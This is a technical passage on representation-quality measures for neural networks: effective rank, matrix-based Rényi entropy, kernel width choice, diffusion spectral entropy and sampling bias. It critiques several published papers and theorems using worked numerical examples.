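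The same change can look like compression under one convention and expansion under the other. If training turned the singular values 10, 1, 1, 1 into 10, 10, 0, 0, the effective rank from singular values would fall from 2.21 to 2, while the effective rank from eigenvalues would rise from 1.18 to 2. Values from different papers are comparable only if the normalisation, centring, order, and numbers of rows and columns all match. Converting one version into another requires the full list of eigenvalues.

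The order matters because a higher $\alpha$ gives large eigenvalues more influence. For the eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank approaches 4 as $\alpha$ approaches 0, and falls towards 1.03 as $\alpha$ grows without limit. Skean and colleagues wrongly write in both papers that small eigenvalues contribute more at larger orders. Order 2 can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because $\sum_i p_i^2$ equals the sum of the squared entries of $K$ divided by the square of its trace (the sum of its diagonal entries).

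Entropy and effective rank also depend on how vector lengths are handled. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues rescale the matrix so that every data point has the same weight, which for a linear kernel means dividing each vector by its length. Skean and colleagues divide the matrix only by its trace, so longer vectors count for more. If four tokens have perpendicular vectors of lengths 10, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank from eigenvalues is 1.18 without rescaling and 4 with it. Without rescaling, a single long vector can therefore make a varied set of tokens look almost one-dimensional.

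### What RankMe was designed to predict

Garrido and colleagues wanted to choose between image models trained without labels. They tested 110 models trained with five methods and different settings, such as the learning rate. For each model they computed RankMe from 25,600 samples, then trained a simple classifier on the model's representations and measured its accuracy.

Among models trained with the same method, those with higher effective rank were generally more accurate, both on ImageNet, the dataset used for training, and on other datasets. But the best model did not always have the highest rank. One method's best model on a dataset of car photographs, for example, did not. Garrido and colleagues conclude that a high rank is necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and they advise against using rank to compare different methods.

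These experiments give only indirect support for plotting effective rank during training. They compared finished models, all trained for 100 epochs, rather than checkpoints of one model. They also measured rank at the output of a component used only during training, but measured accuracy using the output of an earlier layer.

### The eigenvalue decay exponent

Li and colleagues also track $\alpha$-ReQ, which describes how quickly the eigenvalues shrink when they are sorted from largest to smallest. It assumes that they follow a power law:

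$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha_{\text{ReQ}}}.$$

The tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the largest when the exponent is 1 and a hundredth when it is 2. A larger exponent means fewer directions account for most of the spread, so it usually goes with a lower effective rank. This exponent is unrelated to the order of the Rényi entropy, although the two share a letter.

Li and colleagues point out that the exponent, unlike effective rank, does not change with the number of dimensions. If the eigenvalues follow a power law with an exponent of 1, the effective rank is about 180 for a representation with 1,000 dimensions and about 425 for one with 4,000. The exponent is therefore more suitable for comparing models of different widths.

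The exponent is only meaningful if a power law fits the eigenvalues. Li and colleagues report that it does for language models. Garrido and colleagues found that RankMe did better on average than $\alpha$-ReQ at selecting image models, and they object that the assumptions behind $\alpha$-ReQ fail when representations collapse into a few directions. For example, the eigenvalues 100, 1, 1 and 1 drop once and then stay level, so no single exponent describes them well.

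### Spread is not Shannon information

Shannon's mutual information depends on which inputs a representation distinguishes, while matrix-based entropy with a linear kernel depends on how the representations' total squared length is divided among directions. Rotating or uniformly rescaling all the representations changes neither quantity. Stretching one direction more than another changes only the matrix-based entropy.

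In the following examples, all inputs are equally likely, and the effective rank comes from the eigenvalues after centring.

| Where the inputs lie | Effective rank | Mutual information with the input |
|---|---|---|
| Four inputs at the corners of a square | 2 | 2 bits |
| The same square, stretched tenfold in the direction of one side | 1.06 | 2 bits |
| Eight inputs at the corners of a regular octagon | 2 | 3 bits |
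| The same eight inputs, merged in pairs at the corners of a square | 2 | 2 bits |
| Eight inputs at evenly spaced points on a line | 1 | 3 bits |

Stretching the square almost halves the effective rank but loses no information, because the next layer could undo it by dividing one coordinate by ten. Merging the eight inputs in pairs loses one bit of information but leaves the effective rank at 2. We therefore can't tell whether a layer has discarded information about its input from whether the effective rank falls or stays constant.

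The two kinds of entropy can also move in opposite directions. For continuous bell-shaped data, stretching one direction tenfold raises Shannon's differential entropy by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, because the data fill a larger volume. The same stretch lowers the matrix-based entropy if the directions had equal variance beforehand.

The directions with the most spread are not necessarily the ones that matter for accuracy. Li and colleagues tested this on SciQ, a multiple-choice science dataset, where Pythia-1B answered 83.8% of questions correctly. When they kept only the ten directions with the largest eigenvalues, accuracy fell to 22.5%, about the same as guessing among four answers. When they removed only those ten, accuracy was 84.9%. OLMo-2-7B showed the same pattern.

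Li and colleagues take this as a reason to use measures that include all the eigenvalues instead of only the largest. That is reasonable, but the experiment also shows that variance is a poor guide to importance. With singular values of 10, 1, 1 and 1, removing the largest direction raises the effective rank from 1.18 to 3. Such a change would dominate a plot of effective rank, yet removing the largest directions from Pythia-1B barely changed its answers.

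### Prompt entropy and dataset entropy

For prompt entropy, the rows of $Z$ are the $L$ token vectors of one text, so the entropy is at most $\log\min(L, D)$. For dataset entropy, each row is the average of one text's token vectors.

The two can vary independently. Take two texts of two tokens each:

| Tokens of text 1 | Tokens of text 2 | Effective rank within each text | Effective rank across the averages |
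|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 | 1 |

In the first case, the tokens within a text are identical, but the texts differ. In the second, the tokens within a text differ, but averaging them gives both texts the vector (0.5, 0.5). Low prompt entropy therefore does not mean that a layer represents different texts similarly.

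### How far the Gram matrix connects the measures

Skean and colleagues propose matrix-based entropy as a common framework for seven measures of representation quality. Besides prompt entropy, dataset entropy and effective rank, these include curvature and three measures of invariance. Curvature is the average angle between successive steps from one token's vector to the next:

$$\bar C = \frac{1}{L-2}\sum_{k=1}^{L-2}\arccos\frac{v_{k+1}^\top v_k}{\|v_{k+1}\|\,\|v_k\|}, \qquad v_k = z_{k+1}-z_k.$$

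The Gram matrix contains all the dot products needed to calculate this angle, but its eigenvalues are not enough because they do not depend on token order. For example, four tokens at 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, in that order, have zero curvature. In the order 1, 3, 2, 4, the eigenvalues are the same, but the path reverses direction at both middle tokens, so the average angle is 180 degrees.

The invariance measures, InfoNCE, LiDAR and DiME, test whether a model represents altered copies of the same text similarly. Skean and colleagues make the copies by splitting words and adding typing errors. All three measures depend on which copies belong together, and shuffling one set of copies destroys the matches without changing that set's eigenvalues. DiME is the most closely linked to matrix-based entropy, which it uses to compare true pairs with random ones. The framework therefore gives the measures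 a shared starting point, but a layer's entropy does not determine its curvature or invariance.

Skean and colleagues also present three theorems that are meant to make the connections precise. Theorem 1 states that effective rank can never exceed the exponential of matrix-based entropy:

$$\text{EffRank}(Z) \le e^{S_1(Z)}.$$

The singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1 are a counterexample, because the left side is 2.21 and the right side is 1.18. The proof rescales the singular values and the eigenvalues so that each set sums to one, but it still treats each eigenvalue as the square of a singular value, which is no longer true after rescaling. The inequality should be reversed, because squaring makes unequal shares more unequal. The two sides are equal only when all the non-zero singular values are equal.

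Theorem 2 concerns prompt and dataset entropy. Skean and colleagues assume idealised random data and a model that treats all directions alike, and conclude that dataset entropy is larger when every text has maximal prompt entropy than when every text has minimal prompt entropy. But their proof leaves out the division by the trace that is part of their definition. With the division, the entropy of order 2 is

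$$S_2 = \log\frac{(\operatorname{tr}K)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(K^2)}.$$

If $N$ is much smaller than $D$, the averages of the $N$ texts in each extreme case are nearly perpendicular vectors of equal length $r$. The numerator is then about $N^2r^4$ and the denominator about $Nr^4$, so the dataset entropy is about $\log N$ in both cases. The difference that the theorem predicts comes only from $r$, which cancels in the division.

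Theorem 3 starts from a known result about InfoNCE, which here is a loss that falls as a model gets better at matching copies:

$$\log N - \text{InfoNCE} \le I(X;Z) \le H(Z).$$

This is correct for Shannon entropy $H(Z)$, but Skean and colleagues then interpret $H(Z)$ as dataset entropy, which they describe in the proof only as "analogous". The substitution fails for the eight inputs on a line. If their representations are the numbers 1 to 8, the Shannon entropy is 3 bits, and a suitable scoring rule could match all the copies and bring the loss close to zero. The left side would then be close to 3 bits, while the matrix-based entropy is 0.

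Skean and colleagues' measurements do not rely on the theorems, so these errors do not affect them. The group took Theorem 3 to mean that a lower InfoNCE loss implies a higher-entropy and often more robust representation. Yet when they compared the layers of Pythia-410M on 32 text tasks, layers with lower prompt and dataset entropy tended to score better. Garrido and colleagues had compared training runs of image models and found that those with higher rank tended to be more accurate. Both findings can hold, because differences between the layers of one model need not resemble differences between training runs. Neither finding shows whether a rise in entropy or rank between two checkpoints of the same layer is an improvement.

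## Choosing the kernel and its width

The linear kernel scores two representations by their dot product and has no settings. Many studies use a Gaussian kernel instead, which turns the distance $d$ between two representations into a similarity between 0 and 1:

$$\kappa = \exp(-d^2/\sigma^2).$$

The kernel width is $\sigma$. Two points have a similarity near 1 if they are much closer together than $\sigma$, and near 0 if they are much further apart. The width therefore determines which differences between points affect the measure, as bin width does in a binned estimate and temperature does in the soft entropy that Conklin and colleagues compute for language models.

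Some papers divide $d^2$ by $2\sigma^2$ or by $\sigma$ instead. A width of 1 in the first version is equivalent to 1.4 in the formula above, and a value of 10 in the second is equivalent to 3.2, so a reported width is hard to interpret without its formula.

### What the Gaussian kernel changes

The rest of the calculation stays the same, but the result has different properties.

A Gaussian kernel gives every point a similarity of 1 to itself, so long vectors no longer carry more weight than short ones. It depends only on the distances between points, so subtracting the average vector from every representation changes nothing. The entropy can reach $\log N$ for $N$ distinct points, however few dimensions they occupy. For example, four points on a line have an entropy of 0 with a centred linear kernel but up to 2 bits with a Gaussian one.

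In the limits of very small and very large kernel width, the entropy does not depend on what the network has learned. A very small width makes every point similar only to itself, so the normalised matrix has $1/N$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. All $N$ eigenvalues equal $1/N$, and the entropy is $\log N$. A very large width makes all points alike, so every entry is $1/N$, one eigenvalue equals 1, and the entropy is 0.

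Four points at the corners of a rectangle measuring 1 by 10 show what happens in between.

| Width | Similarity across the short side | Similarity across the long side | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 bits |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.00001 | 1.30 bits |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.95 bits |
| 100 | 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.05 bits |

At a width of 3, the points at each end of the rectangle nearly merge, but the two ends remain distinct. The entropy is therefore closer to 1 bit, the value for two groups, than to 2 bits, the value for four separate points.

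### When representations grow

If the width stays at 3 while all the coordinates grow tenfold, the short side becomes 10 and the similarities fall almost to zero. The entropy rises from 1.30 to 2.00 bits, although the arrangement of the points is the same. With the centred linear kernel, the entropy stays at 0.08 bits. A Gaussian kernel depends only on the ratio of distance to width, so if the lengths of a layer's representations grow during training, a fixed width can produce a rising entropy curve without any change in their arrangement.

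Such differences can cover almost the whole range of the measure even in untrained networks. In *Assessing Neural Network Representations During Training Using Noise-Resilient Diffusion Spectral Entropy*, Liao, Liu and colleagues (2023) drew the starting weights of image-recognition networks at random with a standard deviation of either 0.01 or 0.1. Their kernel-based entropy started near 0 with the smaller weights and near its maximum, $\log N$, with the larger ones. The simplest explanation is that larger weights usually spread representations further apart.

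The number of dimensions has a similar effect, because distances between random points grow with it. If the coordinates are independent and standard normal and the kernel is $\exp(-d^2/10)$, the average similarity of two points is 0.19 in 10 dimensions but only 0.00000005 in 100. Liao and colleagues prove that the upper bound on their entropy for such data approaches $\log N$ as the number of dimensions increases. One fixed width is therefore unsuitable for comparing layers or models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

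### Mutual information from two kernel matrices

Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues extend the entropy to pairs of variables. Let $A$ be the normalised kernel matrix of a layer's representations and $B$ that of the labels for the same inputs. Multiplying the matrices entry by entry, written $A \circ B$, gives a matrix in which two inputs are similar only if both their representations and their labels are similar. The joint entropy and mutual information are

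$$S(A,B) = S\!\left(\frac{A\circ B}{\operatorname{tr}(A\circ B)}\right), \qquad I(A;B) = S(A) + S(B) - S(A,B).$$

If all entries of $A$ and $B$ are non-negative and all diagonal entries equal $1/N$, the joint entropy is at least as large as either separate entropy and no larger than their sum. The mutual information then lies between zero and the smaller of $S(A)$ and $S(B)$. Gaussian kernels meet these conditions, but linear kernels generally do not, because dot products can be negative.

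The rectangle again gives a simple test. In one labelling, the two points at one end are "cat" and the two at the other end are "dog". In another, the two points at each end have different labels, so each class lies along a long side. A label kernel that equals 1 for matching labels and 0 for different ones has an entropy of 1 bit for both labellings.

| Width | Information when each end is a class | Information when each long side is a class |
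|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 bits | 1.00 bits |
| 3 | 1.00 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 10 | 0.90 bits | 0.05 bits |
| 100 | 0.05 bits | 0.001 bits |

Shannon's mutual information is 1 bit in every row because each point identifies its label. The kernel version also depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the kernel width. With the kernel version, a variable's mutual information with itself can be less than its entropy. At a width of 3, $I(A;A)$ is 1.13 bits, while $S(A)$ is 1.30 bits. This happens because multiplying a Gaussian kernel matrix by itself entry by entry is equivalent to using a narrower kernel, which raises the joint entropy.

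In the first row, even a random assignment of labels to the four points would give the full label entropy. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues ran into this problem when they used the measure to test whether two variables are independent. They compared each estimate with estimates from 100 random shufflings of one variable. As the width shrank, the estimates for true and shuffled pairs rose towards the same upper limit, and the test became worse at detecting dependence. Shuffling labels is therefore a useful control for any kernel-based measure of label information.

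The number of bits should not be taken literally either. *Entropy-Based Characterisation of the Polarised Regime in Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses the same estimator on another type of network and explicitly avoids interpreting its values as calibrated amounts of information.

### Rules for setting the width

The simplest rule is to use one fixed kernel width for all layers and checkpoints. This preserves real changes in the absolute distances between representations, but it cannot distinguish those changes from a rearrangement of the representations.

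A width proportional to the mean or median distance between points removes the effect of scale. For the rectangle, the mean distance between pairs is 7.0 and the median is 10. Using these as widths gives entropies of 1.07 and 0.95 bits, whatever the rectangle's size. The median is less sensitive to a few distant points. Relative widths suit transformers because most of them rescale each vector before a layer processes it, so the vector's original length has little effect on the layer's calculation. If absolute distance matters, for example because the network adds noise of a fixed size, a relative width hides real changes in scale.

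*Modeling Higher-Order Brain Interactions via a Multi-View Information Bottleneck Framework* (2026) compares the median rule with fixed widths of 0.1, 1, 5 and 10. Its model diagnoses conditions from brain scans and is trained with kernel entropy as part of the objective, taking the median from each small training batch. The median rule gave the highest accuracy on both datasets, 73.16% and 72.41%, and 5 was the best fixed width. This supports adapting the width when entropy is part of the objective, but because accuracy was the only criterion, it does not show which width best describes a trained model's representation.

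*Understanding the Generalization Ability of Deep Learning Algorithms* (Dong, Gong and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for its version of kernel entropy, a narrower kernel brings the theoretical value closer to Shannon's but increases the error of an estimate from a finite sample. The paper usually sets the width from the top 10% to 20% of pairwise distances. Its error bound shrinks with the cube root of the sample size. For a Gaussian kernel, the bound also contains a factor proportional to $\sigma^{-D}$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width and $D$ is the number of dimensions, although the paper calls the bound independent of dimension. Halving the width multiplies this factor by about 1,000 in 10 dimensions, and by far more in the thousands of dimensions of a language model's representations. Narrowing the kernel is therefore not a practical way to approximate Shannon entropy for such representations.

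### Widths chosen with the labels

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, let the labels choose the width. For each layer they searched between 0.1 and 10 times the mean distance in a batch and picked the width that maximised the kernel alignment,

$$\frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij}L_{ij}^2}},$$

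where $K$ is the layer's kernel matrix and $L$ is the labels'. The score is high when inputs with the same label are similar and inputs with different labels are not. The researchers smoothed the chosen widths over successive batches. They fixed the width at 8 for the network's inputs, after finding consistent results between 4 and 12, and at 0.1 for the labels.

This method extended information-plane analysis to much larger networks than the 2017 experiment used. The largest was VGG16, a 16-layer image-recognition network, trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The estimates came from batches of 100 images, averaged over 50 batches and two training runs. On training images, several layers first gained information about the input and the labels (fitting) and later lost information about the input (compression). On test images, fitting was still clear, but only the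 output layer showed compression. Accuracy was about 100% on training images and 90% on test images.

In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, early stopping would have ended training before several layers compressed. This common safeguard against overfitting ends training when validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of steps, here five. Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest that compression may be linked to overfitting, whereas Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had argued that it prevents overfitting. The difference between training and test images fits the suggestion by Wickstrøm and colleagues, but it is weak evidence because it comes from two runs of one large network.

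Choosing the width with the labels also makes a layer's entropy and its information about the input depend on the labels, although neither should. In the rectangle example, the search picks a width of about 4.7 if each end is a class and about 70 if each long side is a class. The entropy of the same four points is 1.15 bits with the first width and 0.08 bits with the second. The estimate of label information uses the labels twice, because they also determine the width. The search favours widths at which the classes look distinct, and in a batch of 100 images some of that distinctness may be accidental.

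The width can also change as classes separate during training, so part of a curve may reflect the changing width. Wickstrøm and colleagues found that their widths settled quickly and then stayed fairly constant, so this problem is less likely to distort the late compression than the early fitting phase. A researcher can test for bias from the width search by choosing the width on one set of inputs and measuring on another, and by repeating the search with shuffled labels.

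### Unit-length vectors and centring

Another way to remove the effect of growing representations is cosine normalisation, which divides every vector by its length. The squared distance between two vectors at an angle $\theta$ is then $2 - 2\cos\theta$, so a fixed width corresponds to a fixed angle. *The Generalization Ridge* (Chang, Deng and Chen, 2025) uses unit-length vectors with a width of $\sigma = 1$ in the kernel $\exp(-d^2/2\sigma^2)$, and *IBNorm* (2025) adopts the same settings.

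These settings make the measure insensitive in some cases. Even two perpendicular vectors have a similarity of 0.37, so 100 mutually perpendicular vectors have an entropy of only 5.1 bits rather than log₂ 100 = 6.6. If every pair has a cosine of 0.9, the entropy is 1.1 bits, and at a cosine of 0.99 it is 0.15 bits. Mutual information with the labels cannot exceed this entropy, so at a cosine of 0.99 the estimate is at most 0.15 bits, even if each vector fully determines its label.

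This limit could affect the main result of Chang and colleagues. They fine-tuned four language models and estimated the mutual information between each layer's last-token representation and the embedding (the initial vector) of the correct next token. One test used sequences of numbers that increase by a constant step and wrap around at a fixed value, with random noise attached. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the estimate rose to 0.272 at layer 10 and fell to 0.019 at layer 12. Meanwhile, the accuracy of predictions read directly from each layer rose from 53% to 93% on sequences that wrapped around at the same value as in training, and fell from 57% to 50% on sequences that wrapped around at other values. They interpret the falling estimate as a shift from general rules to memorisation.

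The value at layer 12 is too low to be Shannon information. Sequences like those in training had 13 equally likely answers, and predicting the answer correctly 93% of the time requires about 3 bits of information about it. The estimate may be low because the last layer's vectors point in nearly the same direction, which would make them almost indistinguishable at a kernel width of 1. Chang and colleagues found the same trend with two other kernels, but they report no test of other widths. Different kernels could agree if the vectors are crowded together, so testing several widths would be more informative. The accuracies do show that the last layers improved on familiar sequences and got worse on the others.

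Centring the vectors does not change a Gaussian kernel if they keep their lengths, but it can have a large effect if done before cosine normalisation. In the example with a cosine of 0.99, subtracting the average vector before normalising removes the shared direction and raises the entropy from 0.15 to 5.1 bits.

A researcher can also centre the kernel matrix itself, by removing the average of each row and column. As the width grows very large, the entropy then approaches not zero but the value for a centred linear kernel, which is 0.08 bits for the rectangle. But the centred matrix contains negative entries, so the guarantees for mutual information no longer hold.

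A centred linear measure avoids the choice of width. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses such a measure and divides it by $\log D$ to give a number between 0 and 1. Uniform growth of the representations does not affect the measure, but it cannot be used to count clusters that lie along one line.

### The order of the entropy

The order $\alpha$ usually matters less than the width. *High-Order Triadic Functional Connectivity in the Brain and Beyond* (2026) uses a Gaussian kernel with an order of 1.01 because this order is close to Shannon's case and numerically stable. For the rectangle at a width of 3, raising the order from 1 to 1.01 lowers the entropy by only 0.003 bits, while raising it from 1 to 2 lowers the entropy from 1.30 to 1.15 bits.

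Larger changes in order also affect which width works best. Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues found that their independence test needed a smaller width at higher orders. Higher orders give more weight to the largest eigenvalues, which usually reflect broad differences between points, and a narrower kernel brings back some of the finer differences.

### Diffusion spectral entropy

Liao and colleagues add a second setting that controls how much fine detail counts. Their measure, diffusion spectral entropy, treats the representations as places that a random walker can visit:

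1. Compute the similarities with the kernel $\exp(-d^2/\sigma)$.
2. Divide each similarity by the square roots of the two points' total similarities, which reduces the influence of crowded regions.
3. Rescale each row to sum to 1, so that its entries are the probabilities of stepping from one point to each of the others or staying put.
4. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of this matrix and raise their absolute values to the power $t$, called the diffusion time.
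5. Divide the results by their sum and compute the entropy.

The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and raising the smaller ones to a power shrinks them, so differences within a cluster disappear first. For $k$ completely separate clusters, the entropy approaches $\log k$ as $t$ grows. For the rectangle at a width of 3 (a $\sigma$ of 9 in this formula), it is 1.30 bits at $t=1$, 1.03 at $t=2$ and 1.00 at $t=10$, the value for two clusters. The width still matters because it determines which points are neighbours in the first step. If it is so small that every point is isolated, all eigenvalues equal 1 and the points don't merge at any diffusion time.

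Liao and colleagues' version of mutual information subtracts the average entropy within each class from the entropy of all the points. Sample size could distort this difference. If 10,000 points in ten equal classes are all isolated, the total entropy is log₂ 10,000 and each class has an entropy of log₂ 1,000. The difference is 3.3 bits, the full label entropy, even if the labels are random. They avoid this by computing the total entropy on a random subset the size of one class, which reduces the difference in this example to zero.

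They tracked the second-to-last layer of six image-recognition networks on three datasets, with three random starts. Entropy rose similarly whether the networks trained on correct labels or memorised random ones. Diffusion mutual information with the labels rose during training on correct labels but stayed near zero with random labels, so, unlike entropy, it distinguished the two cases. Information about the input rose on MNIST, but on the other two datasets it mostly fell after an initial rise.

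The shape of the curve also depended on the starting entropy. Entropy that started low only rose, while entropy that started high fell and then rose. A researcher who saw just one of these curves could mistake an effect of the starting weights for a stage of learning. In the experiment with two weight scales, the networks that started with low entropy learned faster and ended with better accuracy. But the weight scale also affects how well a network trains, so this doesn't show that low entropy caused the improvement.

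Across 962 finished ImageNet models, diffusion mutual information with the labels had a strong positive correlation with accuracy, while entropy and information about the input had no strong relation to it. *Exploring the Manifold of Neural Networks Using Diffusion Geometry* (2024) also found higher label information in more accurate networks across three architectures. These comparisons support using the label measure to rank finished image classifiers, but they are not evidence of what a change between two checkpoints of a language model means.

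### Checking whether a curve depends on the width

A researcher can test a curve by recomputing it at several widths. The distances need computing only once per checkpoint, so most of the extra computation is finding the eigenvalues. The range should include widths below and above the typical distance between points, but results close to 0 or $\log N$ are not very informative, because the measure can barely change there.

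Trying a range of fixed widths is not enough. Suppose four representations form a 10 by 10 square at the first checkpoint, a 1 by 10 rectangle at the second, and the same rectangle enlarged tenfold at the third.

| Width | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint | Third checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 2.00 bits | 1.30 bits | 2.00 bits |
| Fixed at 10 | 1.80 bits | 0.95 bits | 1.90 bits |
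| Fixed at 30 | 0.59 bits | 0.30 bits | 1.30 bits |
| 0.3 times the median distance | 2.00 bits | 1.30 bits | 1.30 bits |
| The median distance | 1.80 bits | 0.95 bits | 0.95 bits |
| 3 times the median distance | 0.59 bits | 0.30 bits | 0.30 bits |

The fall between the first two checkpoints appears in every row. The later rise appears at all three fixed widths but at none of the relative ones, because the rectangle changed only in size. Researchers could report that the points moved into two pairs and that the distances then grew tenfold, but they should not describe that growth as a gain in diversity.

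The same test applies to claims about timing. If the entropy peaks at step 10,000 with one width and at step 50,000 with another, the data do not support a single turning point. For mutual information, the researcher should also shuffle the labels at each width and check that the change is larger than in the shuffled curves. The main text should include only the rises, falls and turning points that persist across the informative relative widths, alongside the full set of curves. The researcher should describe a change that appears only at fixed widths as a change of scale, and state the range for one that appears only in a narrow range of relative widths.

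## Choosing the inputs and the sample size

The linear kernel has no width to choose, but the result still depends on which inputs the researcher runs through the network. Entropy, effective rank and mutual information all describe a model together with a sample of inputs, so changing either can change the value.

### A layer that copies its input

Take a layer of two neurons that copies its two-dimensional input unchanged. If the two coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, the eigenvalue shares are 0.5 and 0.5, and the effective rank is 2. If the first coordinate has a variance of 9 instead, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective rank is

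$$e^{-(0.9\ln 0.9\,+\,0.1\ln 0.1)} \approx 1.38.$$

The effective rank is almost a third lower, although no weight has changed.

A change in the mix of data can do the same. Suppose the representations of web pages vary only along the first direction and those of computer code only along the second, with equal variance and the same mean. The effective rank is 2 for a sample with equal parts of each and 1.38 for a sample with 90% web pages. If a developer cuts the share of code from 50% to 10% partway through training, a researcher who measures each checkpoint on the current training batch will see effective rank fall and may mistake this for compression by the model.

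*NITP* measured effective rank on training batches. If its two training runs used the same data in the same order, a change in the data could not by itself explain the gap between their curves, though it could still affect the shape of each curve.

### How much real curves depend on the inputs

Skean and colleagues altered Wikipedia texts in three ways and measured the prompt entropy of each layer of Pythia-410M.

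Skean and colleagues first replaced a growing share of each text's tokens with a token from the same text. In their example with a replacement rate of one half, "Mint" replaces many of the other words. Prompt entropy fell sharply in the middle layers, and they conclude that the model recognises repetition and discards the redundancy. But repetition also lowers the entropy of the input. If 100 tokens have perpendicular embeddings of equal length, their entropy is log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. If 50 of them become the same token, the entropy drops to 3.8 bits and the effective rank falls from 100 to 14, all before the first layer. A fall in the middle layers is evidence of what those layers do only if it is larger than the fall in the input.

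The second test drew the replacements at random from the model's whole vocabulary. Prompt entropy rose, mainly in the first few layers, while deeper layers changed less. Part of the effect again comes from the input, because ordinary text repeats words such as "the", while random draws from tens of thousands of tokens rarely produce the same one twice.

Longer texts had higher prompt entropy, though normalised entropy grew more slowly with length. Some increase is expected because the maximum possible entropy rises with the number of tokens. A researcher who tracks prompt entropy therefore needs texts of the same length at every checkpoint.

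These inputs were extreme on purpose. Two other groups tested whether a training curve keeps its shape on different kinds of ordinary text.

Conklin and colleagues measured the checkpoints of OLMo2 7B on three datasets: C4, a broad crawl of the web; Tulu, which they use elsewhere as a source of human preference data; and MMLU, a set of exam-style questions. On all three, the model first gained information and then compressed, but mutual information was higher on Tulu and MMLU than on C4. They suggest this is because Tulu and MMLU are more specialised. Sample size is another possible cause. Exam questions are usually shorter than web pages, so the same number of them contains fewer tokens, and estimates of mutual information tend to be too high when there are few examples of each token.

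Li and colleagues used 15,000 web texts of at most 512 tokens to compute their main curves, in which effective rank falls, rises and falls again. In an appendix, they recomputed the curves for OLMo-2 1B with different numbers and lengths of texts. They also tried other datasets on that model and on Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The three phases appeared every time. However, they varied the number and length of texts only on OLMo-2 1B, which is fairly small. Larger models have longer vectors and may need more texts. Li and colleagues also did not vary which token represents each text.

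Image models give similar evidence about rankings. Garrido and colleagues measured the effective rank of their models on several datasets and found correlations above 0.99 between effective rank on ImageNet and on other datasets. The relation was less clear for photographs of cars, which overlap little with ImageNet.

So the shape of a curve or the order of a set of models can carry over between datasets even when the values do not. This has been found for particular models and datasets, and it can fail. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, for example, effective rank fell much further on text than on the time series used to retrain the model. The datasets where the pattern held in the other studies were all fairly close to the models' training data, whereas this model was being retrained from text to time series.

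### Last token, average token or all tokens

A text of 500 tokens gives 500 vectors per layer, and researchers differ in how they turn these into rows of the table $Z$. Li and colleagues keep only the last token's vector, because it can draw on the whole text and directly determines the next prediction. Dataset entropy uses the average vector of each text, and prompt entropy uses all the token vectors of one text. Conklin and colleagues pool the token vectors from all texts.

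A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each token's vector has two coordinates. The first depends on the topic, is the same for every token in a text, and has variance 1 across texts. The second depends on the word, is independent across tokens, and has variance 9.

| Rows of the table | Variance from topic | Variance from word | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token from each text | 1 | 9 | 1.38 |
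| All tokens from many texts | 1 | 9 | 1.38 |
| Average of 9 tokens from each text | 1 | 1 | 2.00 |
| Average of 81 tokens from each text | 1 | 0.11 | 1.38 |
| All tokens from one text | 0 | 9 | 1.00 |

Averaging over a text's tokens cancels the differences between words but keeps the differences between topics, so the topic dominates more as texts get longer. In this example, lengthening the texts from 9 tokens to 81 lowers the effective rank of the averages from 2 to 1.38, even though the layer stays the same.

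Real last tokens are also atypical. A complete text usually ends with a punctuation mark, while one truncated at 512 tokens can end on any word. Changing the maximum length therefore changes both how much context the last token has and how often it is a full stop.

Pooling all tokens quickly gives a large table, but rows from the same text are not independent. Ten thousand tokens from 20 texts cover at most 20 topics, so a researcher should report the number of texts as well as the number of tokens. Pooling also gives common words more weight, and a single beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token can outweigh all the others.

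### How many inputs are enough

A sample that is too small makes effective rank too low. The reason is easiest to see for the order-2 version, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, which neuroscientists call the participation ratio. If all the representations have length 1 and the researcher does not centre them, this equals one divided by the average squared cosine between pairs of representations. The usual calculation includes the pairing of each input with itself, which always has a cosine of 1. These self-pairs make up $1/N$ of all pairs in a sample of $N$ inputs. If $d$ is the value for an unlimited number of inputs, the estimate $\hat d$ satisfies, on average,

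$$\frac{1}{\hat d} = \frac{1}{N} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\frac{1}{d}.$$

In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) derive an approximation of this kind for centred representations of similar length. Their approximation includes another term for experiments that record only some of a brain's neurons. Researchers can record every neuron in an artificial network, so only the number of inputs matters.

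| Number of inputs | Estimate when the true value is 50 | Estimate when the true value is 500 | Ratio of the two estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34 | 83 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 334 | 7.0 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 476 | 9.6 |

If the researcher uses more inputs for later checkpoints, effective rank can appear to rise even when the model hasn't changed. Using the same small number throughout avoids this and keeps checkpoints in the right order on average, but it makes increases look smaller. With 100 inputs, a tenfold rise looks like a 2.5-fold one. Binned mutual information has a worse problem, because it can get stuck at the logarithm of the sample size.

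Chun and colleagues correct the bias by averaging only over products of different inputs. In the simple case above, this means leaving out the self-pairs. They tested the correction on Llama 3, an open language model, using the last tokens of 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a random tenth of the sentences, or about 48, the ordinary estimate was much too low at every layer. It still showed dimensionality rising towards the middle layers and then falling, but not the finer differences between layers that appeared in the corrected estimate.

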